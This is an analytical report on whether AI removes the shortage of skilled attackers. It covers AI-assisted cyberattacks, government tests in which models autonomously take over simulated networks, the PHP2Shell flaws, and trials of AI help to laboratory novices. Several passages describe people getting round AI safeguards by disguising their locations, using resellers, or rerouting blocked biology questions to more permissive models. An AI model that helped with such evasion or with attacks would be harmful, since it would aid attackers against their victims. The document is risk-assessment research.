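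That report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI services, several financially motivated criminals and a state spy. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that, by Anthropic's account, would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. One French-speaking criminal collected 1.8 million phone apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

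Anthropic picked the cases in the report because they were unusual, so they don't justify CyberScoop's conclusion that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. State hackers use AI too, so the most skilled groups may have kept their lead while everyone became more capable. For example, one operator whom Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence had automated much of a campaign against Ukrainian and European officials.

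In all the cyber cases, the attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, which anyone could pay for, rather than its strongest, Fable and Mythos. The cases therefore probably understate what an attacker could do with the strongest models. Anthropic also cannot see attacks that used other companies' models or models running on the attacker's own computers.

Security companies, which investigate from the victim's side, have reached similar conclusions. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, studied a Chinese-speaking criminal group that used AI throughout its attacks on web servers. Talos judged that AI lets such groups attack on a larger scale and with less of the expertise that the later stages of an intrusion used to require. This is an analyst's judgement, since nobody can observe how the group would have done without AI.

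### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models more systematically, on simulated company networks built by experts. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a long series of steps to take it over. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A 30% success rate is still useful to an attacker, because software can try again. If the attempts were independent, five would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

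On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert someone. The simulations had no defenders or security software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The Decoder reports that AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI did conclude that the model was capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. The 50-person firm in Irregular's essay fits that description.

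The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI sees this ability as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. If so, more models will acquire it whether or not their developers intend it.

Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The companies that made the two models have since released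 stronger ones.

Criminals may not be able to use the strongest models, because developers restrict who can use them or what the models will do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's 2025 tests of cyber ability. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it cautions that this finding does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

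### How much expertise attackers still need

A small model can do very little by itself. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines, then searched for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The experiment was too narrow to show that AI succeeds with expert help and fails without it, though it is sometimes read that way.

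| How the researchers ran the model | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| With tools and test data that they had built by hand | 9 of 9 |
| Alone, if it had to make the program crash | 0 of 9 |
| Alone, if it only had to point to the right line | 2 of 9 |

The nines in the table are numbers of flaws, not attempts, and no expert worked alongside the model. The researchers had put the expertise into the tools, which they improved over five versions using the same nine flaws. Conventional testing software did almost all the work, and another part of the system also found the one flaw that the researchers credited to the model.

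This is good evidence that elaborate tools can make a model look more capable in a test than it is, but poor evidence about frontier models. Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of the model and say they cannot tell whether a larger one would have managed without the tools. Mythos Preview's results suggest that a much stronger model needs far less help.

Riegler and colleagues accept that the typical attacker is harmless without an expert to build the tools. But they argue that states and organised criminals already have the expertise, and that good tools become available to everyone once somebody publishes them. Script kiddies got their programs this way.

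*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for human skill. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone.

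| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internal network | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | no |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |

The AI alone found more weaknesses than the average person in either group, but only in the outer part of the network. People working with the AI got much further in. They intervened 1,131 times in total, most often to tell the agent what to do next, and many of these interventions came after they had broken into something. The highest score went to an exceptional expert working without AI.

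AI made a large difference to these testers, but they were not beginners. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, including the 20 without AI, and a complete novice would probably have failed at that. The study is therefore better evidence about how AI saves skilled attackers time than about whether it creates new ones. If a tester with AI can do in a day what used to take several days, an expert criminal has time to consider smaller targets.

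Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. It was not the strongest AI available, and a frontier model might have reached the internal network without help.

People with AI were also more careless. Fifteen of the 20 attacked systems they had been told to leave alone, making 505 such attacks in total, while two of the 20 people without AI made eight. Criminals have no such rules to break, but this much stray activity could give defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

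### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 many people thought they were about to see what happens when AI removes the shortage of attackers. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to examine the code.

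Word of the flaws known as PHP2Shell leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the people installing the updates. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. If expertise had no longer been scarce, criminals might have taken over millions of small websites within days.

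*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the developers released fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said PHP2Shell was harder to exploit than expected.

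SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* then reported the first confirmed successes. By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but there were still no reports of successful mass attacks.

Within days there was news of real victims, and they were not small businesses. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China had taken full control of 25 servers, and describes the group's attack software as AI-assisted. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, puts the number at 24 firewalls and says the group had targets in four countries. Arghire (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* that two of the machines belonged to an organisation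 affiliated with the US government.

Attackers also obtained password data from a European government body. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs that they had used AI agents. So AI seems to have helped some attackers exploit the flaws, but the known victims were the sort of targets that had always attracted experts.

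Small websites were not hacked in large numbers, for several possible reasons. The attack was difficult, so few attackers may have had the skill to carry it out, even with AI to help. Many organisations reacted unusually fast, and some, including Japanese banks, went offline. Groups that had a working attack may have saved it for valuable targets, since using it widely would have made it easier to detect. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, especially at firms with nobody to look for them.

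Criminals compromised 17,064 sites through an old flaw in the website add-on, using publicly available code, and succeeded on more than a third of the sites they tried. PHP2Shell was newer and harder, and despite millions of attempts the confirmed victims number in the dozens. The difficulty of a particular attack still seems to matter a great deal, but it can fall quickly once somebody turns the attack into a program that others can run.

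In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. For organisations that patch late, the danger continued after October. Arghire found that many servers were running outdated PHP when the fixes came out. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack path, so even owners who had installed the October fixes would have to update again.

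## Biological weapons know-how and the trial of 153 laboratory novices

Laboratory skill is harder to hand over than a hacking program. Published methods leave out much of what experienced scientists do, such as noticing early that an experiment is going wrong. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Many of them think its scarcity helps explain why biological attacks are so rare.

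Their usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with graduate degrees in science. It tried several times to use the biological agents it had made but, as far as investigators could establish, killed nobody with them. The cult used a chemical weapon in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people.

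The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared Aum with several state weapons programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She concluded that money, equipment and published science are not enough unless people with the right experience can work together for a long time. Secrecy makes this harder, because members of a hidden programme cannot freely consult outsiders or even one another.

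Aum is only one case, and haste and bad management may have hurt it as much as a lack of skills. Its scientists were also not novices. Their failure suggests that a general scientific education is not enough, but it is weak evidence about what an untrained person could do with a knowledgeable adviser available at any hour.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can be that adviser. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 adults around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying something related to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

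For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for part of the laboratory work of producing a virus. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the goal of each task, but no instructions or teaching beyond safety training. Participants could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

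The main measure was how many people completed all three of the tasks that the researchers considered central.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the core task on which AI seemed to help most | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| The same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

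The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was one person, which is too small to be meaningful. If AI had no effect, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four.

AI did seem to help people make progress through the tasks. The difference in the table's second row falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The third row's difference meets it, but that row excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many comparisons the researchers made. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The share of people who reached each stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked across the tasks. The exception was completing another core task.

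Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach manual skills better than text. They also wonder whether participants knew how to get the most out of the models. For example, four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But on the one task where the researchers could test this, heavy users of AI did no better than light users.

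The trial left out much of what a real project would involve. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another. So even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could carry out such a project alone. In other ways the trial was harder than a real project, because someone working privately could take more than eight weeks and ask others for advice.

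### What the numbers can rule out

Nine successes are too few to measure anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range. The range includes a ratio of 1, which means no effect, and extends down to a reduction of about a quarter. The trial therefore does not establish that AI helped, although the estimated probability that it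 did is about 86%.

For completing all three core tasks, the same method gave an estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would complete them with the internet alone, as in the trial, the best estimate with AI would be 87, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with AI doubling the number of novices who succeed.

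The interval makes the fivefold or tenfold effect that some people had feared very unlikely. But it applies to the average novice, on these tasks, over eight weeks, with the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show how much later models could help, or how much AI could help exceptional people. If AI turned one novice in 1,000 into a competent virologist, a trial with 77 AI users would probably not include such a person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

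One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a research group that tests AI models, notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The first trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, roughly the cost of writing a good set of biology test questions. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such a trial well, and that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.

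An earlier trial at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was too small to settle much. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day procedure to carry out. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

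The Los Alamos researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The model in the final study did not seem to make this mistake, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on how AI helps or hinders people at each step, because they doubt that such trials can be large enough for conventional statistics.

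### What forecasters expected

The result of the larger trial surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The 77 were made up of 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median answers.

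| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well novices without AI would do by a factor of more than four. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn, which would be weak evidence that tacit knowledge matters. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

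Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

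If 25% of novices succeeded with AI in a repeat of the trial and only 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold effect on novices would thus only roughly double their first estimate, presumably because they think much of that risk comes from accidents or from people who already have training. They did not expect such an effect soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

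### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and answered many questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 knew some science and programming, and most did one long task either with or without AI.

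Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures compare odds, not accuracy. The effect is still large, and the interval excludes the possibility that AI made no difference. Because accuracy started so low, novices with AI still failed more than four times in five.

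Specialists also find these problems hard. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and may have done better with more time. On most of the tests, the best AI model alone beat the novices using AI, so the novices often failed to get the models' best answers or to accept them.

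On one long task, AI did not help novices, who scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given both groups a published paper containing the most important information, and they suspect this is why the usual advantage disappeared. If so, much of AI's benefit on computer-based tasks comes from finding the right information.

The results at the computer and in the laboratory are compatible. Copying a correct answer from a model is enough to complete a task at the computer, but in the laboratory a person must still recognise that the answer is correct, choose the right supplies from a long list and do the work by hand.

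### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The conversations with the models suggest that the explanation is more complicated than good advice given to novices who lacked the practical skill to use it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint study by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, and RAND, a policy research institute. The researchers went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and examined one of the core tasks, the one that the AI group had been less likely to complete.

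Before the hands-on part of this task, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 reached this step. The notebooks show that only 29 used the right choices in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The original study had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which suggested that nearly all the failures happened at the laboratory bench.

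The recount makes the manual work appear easier, because it raises the success rate among people who started with a workable plan from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Of the 48 people who failed, out of 60 in total, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however good their manual skills were.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so some of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a lack of correct information. They acknowledge that many of the 31 might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41% is too optimistic for everyone else. These counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people with only the internet made these mistakes more or less often.

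The finding matters mainly because bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a rough guess about one task out of five, but it suggests that the forecasters' 7% for 2026 may be too low, since they made that forecast before anyone had published this account of what went wrong. A new trial with current models would be a much better guide than either number.

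### Whether inexperience protects anyone

Even before the reanalysis, some biosecurity researchers thought their colleagues relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Somebody can learn basic manual skills in days with a supervisor or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions, or working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented, can take years.

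Jia and colleagues argue that treating all of these as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. Universities in the United States awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. Ordinary people can evidently learn basic laboratory skills. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but maintain that the simplest routes to causing harm do not require it.

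The trial gives them some support. Experts had expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it without a mentor or AI. But fewer than one in ten participants completed all three core tasks, even though they had a free, fully stocked laboratory and about 150 hours to use it. Using several basic skills in succession without a serious mistake is evidently much harder than learning them one at a time.

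In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND's Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people can put into words most of what a determined person needs to know for a technical project, and that AI models were already doing so in 2024. Safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may therefore, they argue, give a false sense of security. They based this partly on conversations in which models gave guidance that Brent and McKelvey judged accurate. These conversations show what a model can explain, but not whether a beginner could follow it. When Hong and colleagues tested that with somewhat newer models, most beginners could not.

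Other researchers still consider the barrier important. *Barriers to Bioweapons* remains the fullest statement of that view, and a recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), finds that although AI gives non-experts easier access to biological information, their lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill still holds them back significantly. Some of this knowledge is also spread across a group, because members of a laboratory know different things and correct one another. A person working alone with a chatbot has no such colleagues, and it is unclear how far a model can replace them. It can supply information from many specialities, but it can only check the work that the person thinks to show it.

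Both sides think expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether someone needs it to cause serious harm. The public evidence cannot settle this, because a direct test would mean watching novices try to make something dangerous.

The trial indicates that inexperience greatly reduces the number of people who could succeed but does not stop everyone. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and others might have done so with more time. The shortage of hackers gives small firms the same partial protection.

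### People who already have training

AI may help people with scientific training more than it helps novices. A trained biologist can tell when a model's answer is wrong, knows what to ask next and already has laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues think this may be why scientists report that AI speeds up their research while novices in the trial gained so little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the related point that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

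If that is right, every improvement in the models helps trained people first. Success by novices in a trial would then be a late warning, because people with some training would have benefited from the same models for months or years. Past attackers also tended to have training. Aum's members included university graduates, and the FBI concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

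The counterargument is that novices far outnumber biology graduates. Suppose that one adult in a million, an invented figure, would carry out a biological attack if able to. That would be 260 of the 260 million adults in America. At the rate that Jia and colleagues cite, American universities produce about 2.6 million biology graduates in 20 years, of whom two or three would be willing. Graduates would then be the greater danger only if each was more than about 100 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

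That could well be true while hardly any novice can succeed, but the ratio would shrink if AI improved novices' chances faster than graduates'. If Schneier is right about the moral effect of long training, willing graduates would be even rarer than this calculation assumes. Trained people may therefore be the main concern at first and untrained people later, with no clear point at which the concern shifts.

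Measuring how much AI helps experts is difficult. METR's article points out that experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do, so two randomly chosen groups may not be alike unless they are large. One solution is to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, then compare that expert's results. METR's article recommends starting pilot studies now.

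### Scientists who used Claude

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also have supported a biological weapons programme. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence from its own service. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. The users had disguised their locations or gone through resellers, because Anthropic does not offer its service where they were.

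The amount of help they received varied. In one case, Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer later changed it to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

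Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models confined this work to some of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had provided mostly clerical help. In a third case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two researchers met little resistance because Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists working on something new.

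People who read the report disagreed about how alarming it was. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed it before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed the report, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to build pathogens.

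The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz was more cautious, saying that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). To judge that, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Using a false location might be a sign of secrecy, or it might mean only that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Armies also have ordinary reasons to study disease, and the American military funds such research to protect its troops.

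Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's, which assumes an intention that Anthropic said it could not establish. Anthropic also did not present the cases as a sign that an attack was near. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But scientists may not know what their programme is for. Anthropic pointed out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

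The cases show that trained scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions, which gives some support to the view that experts gain first. They cannot show how experts compare with novices, because Anthropic chose five notable cases and its filters are better at stopping crude requests, such as a beginner openly asking for a weapon. Specialists ask the same questions whether they are working on a treatment or a weapon, so Anthropic concluded that filtering by content could not be enough and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has reason to trust.

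## How a threat model should count a barrier that is wearing away

AI has weakened attacker scarcity to some degree in all five cases, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Harm | What was scarce | Evidence that AI can supply it | What is still scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance in minority languages | Police and censors who read the language | Moderate: general models read Tibetan and Uyghur fairly well, but outsiders cannot test the state's own systems | Political judgement, reliable data |
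| Analysis of bulk personal data | Analysts' time | Strong in experiments, very thin on what agencies do | Investigators to check matches, officials willing to take part |
| Scams tailored to one victim | Time for each victim, fluency in the victim's language | Strong on cost, weak on total losses | Ways to move money, specialists for the final stage |
| Cyberattacks on small targets | Experts' time, amateurs' skill | Strong in tests and misuse reports, weak on harm to small firms | Criminal organisation, time to exploit each break-in |
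| Biological weapons know-how | Training and laboratory practice | Strong at a computer, inconclusive in the laboratory | Physical work, expert judgement |

The evidence is strongest where researchers watched a model do a whole task, such as searching mailboxes or taking over a simulated network, and weakest where the harm happens inside a secretive agency or a full test would be dangerous. Most of what remains scarce is hard to supply as text. Anyone writing a threat model has to decide how much protection that scarcity gives, and for how long.

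### The risk chain

One way to decide is to list the things that must all be true for an attack to do harm, and multiply them:

**risk = people with a motive × share who are capable × chance of success × damage from each success**

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of this kind to ask whether amateurs, resentful scientists or governments were most likely to cause a biological disaster. The same arithmetic works for ordinary crime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people would like to rob small firms online and 1% of them know how. Each of those 100 people tries once a year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success costs a firm $100,000, the firms lose $1 million a year in total.

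If AI increases the number of capable people among the 10,000 tenfold, losses rise tenfold to $10 million, provided that the newcomers succeed as often as the others and nothing else limits them. But thieves also need launderers, and if the available launderers can handle only 20 thefts a year, losses just double. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so where 40% of attempts already succeed, better tools can multiply the successes from the same number of attempts by at most 2.5.

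Sandberg and Nelson assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, and that powerful actors are more likely to complete each step of an attack. Under those assumptions, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but weak actors quickly become more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. The same effect appears with invented figures for 1,000 amateurs, who each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and one state programme, which has a 90% chance.

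| Steps that must all succeed | Expected successes, 1,000 amateurs | Expected successes, one state programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |

An AI model that reliably performs a step effectively removes that step from the chain. Removing three of the five steps makes the amateurs a thousand times more dangerous, but the state programme only 1.4 times more dangerous. A model that adds little to what experts can do may therefore still change who is likely to attack.

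The result is different if one step is far harder than the rest. If the amateurs had only a one-in-a-million chance at one of the last two steps, perfect help with the other would raise their expected successes tenfold, but only from 0.0001 to 0.001. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has such a step and that AI does not make it easier, so only a well-funded programme could create a new organism capable of global catastrophe. He offers the argument as theory, in the absence of data. It also covers only new agents with very large consequences, so it is less reassuring about smaller attacks.

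Multiplying can also make attackers look weaker than they are. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out that attackers often have more than one way past an obstacle. For example, an intruder can get into a network by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If each route independently works 30% of the time, an intruder who can try both gets in 51% of the time.

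### Whether the willing are able

The simple chain assumes that skill and willingness are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 people could carry out some attack and one of them would. AI then makes another 9,000 people capable. If the newcomers are as willing as the first group, there are now 10 attackers. If they are three times as willing, there are 28, and if they are a third as willing, there are 4. So the same tenfold growth in the number of capable people could multiply the danger by anything from 4 to 28.

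The philosopher Toby Ord's main worry, in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, is that as a technology spreads, the pool of people who can use it may grow thousands or millions of times larger, and so may the chance that it includes someone with a very rare wish to kill on a huge scale. The blog series that quotes him is sceptical of such estimates. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further and holds that many people and groups already have the motive and lack only the technology. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy counts an inherited cultural prohibition on using biology as a weapon as an obstacle separate from a lack of know-how. AI does not obviously weaken that prohibition.

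Research on terrorists is mixed on their competence. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among violent Islamists than chance would predict. They attributed this to outlook and frustrated careers, not to a demand for technical skill. In *"Dumb" Yet Deadly* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney found that Islamist militants in Britain and Spain often made basic practical mistakes. Having a degree evidently doesn't make someone good at carrying out an attack, and Aum Shinrikyo's scientists are another example of this.

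Motive is hard to measure separately from ability, because people tend to plan only what they think they can do. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that scholars most often attribute the absence of epidemic terrorism to its difficulty, which is also part of the reason so few people try. If they are right, making the task easier would also lead more people to want to attempt it.

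Righetti estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by one person or a group of up to five. He assumed that a capable biologist with a doctorate and laboratory experience is ten times as likely to try to cause one in a given year as a capable science graduate, and 30 times as likely as a capable person from the rest of the population. He then imagined AI that made an extra 10% of science graduates able to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan. The number of capable people rose 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%.

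The gap exists because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considered less likely to try. It would have been wider if he had not assumed that people in those groups would try twice as often once AI could help them. These rates are informed guesses, because there have been too few lone biological attackers to calculate them from past cases. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

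### What experts think stops a ransomware gang

Cybercrime is common enough to supply better data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by a leading state. To estimate the expected yearly damage from each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, for the best models of late 2025, and for hypothetical models able to complete every task in two hacking benchmarks.

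AI from late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. For ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, the models predicted that more attackers would target small firms but that little would change for large ones. This fits the idea that the shortage of capable attackers had mainly protected small firms.

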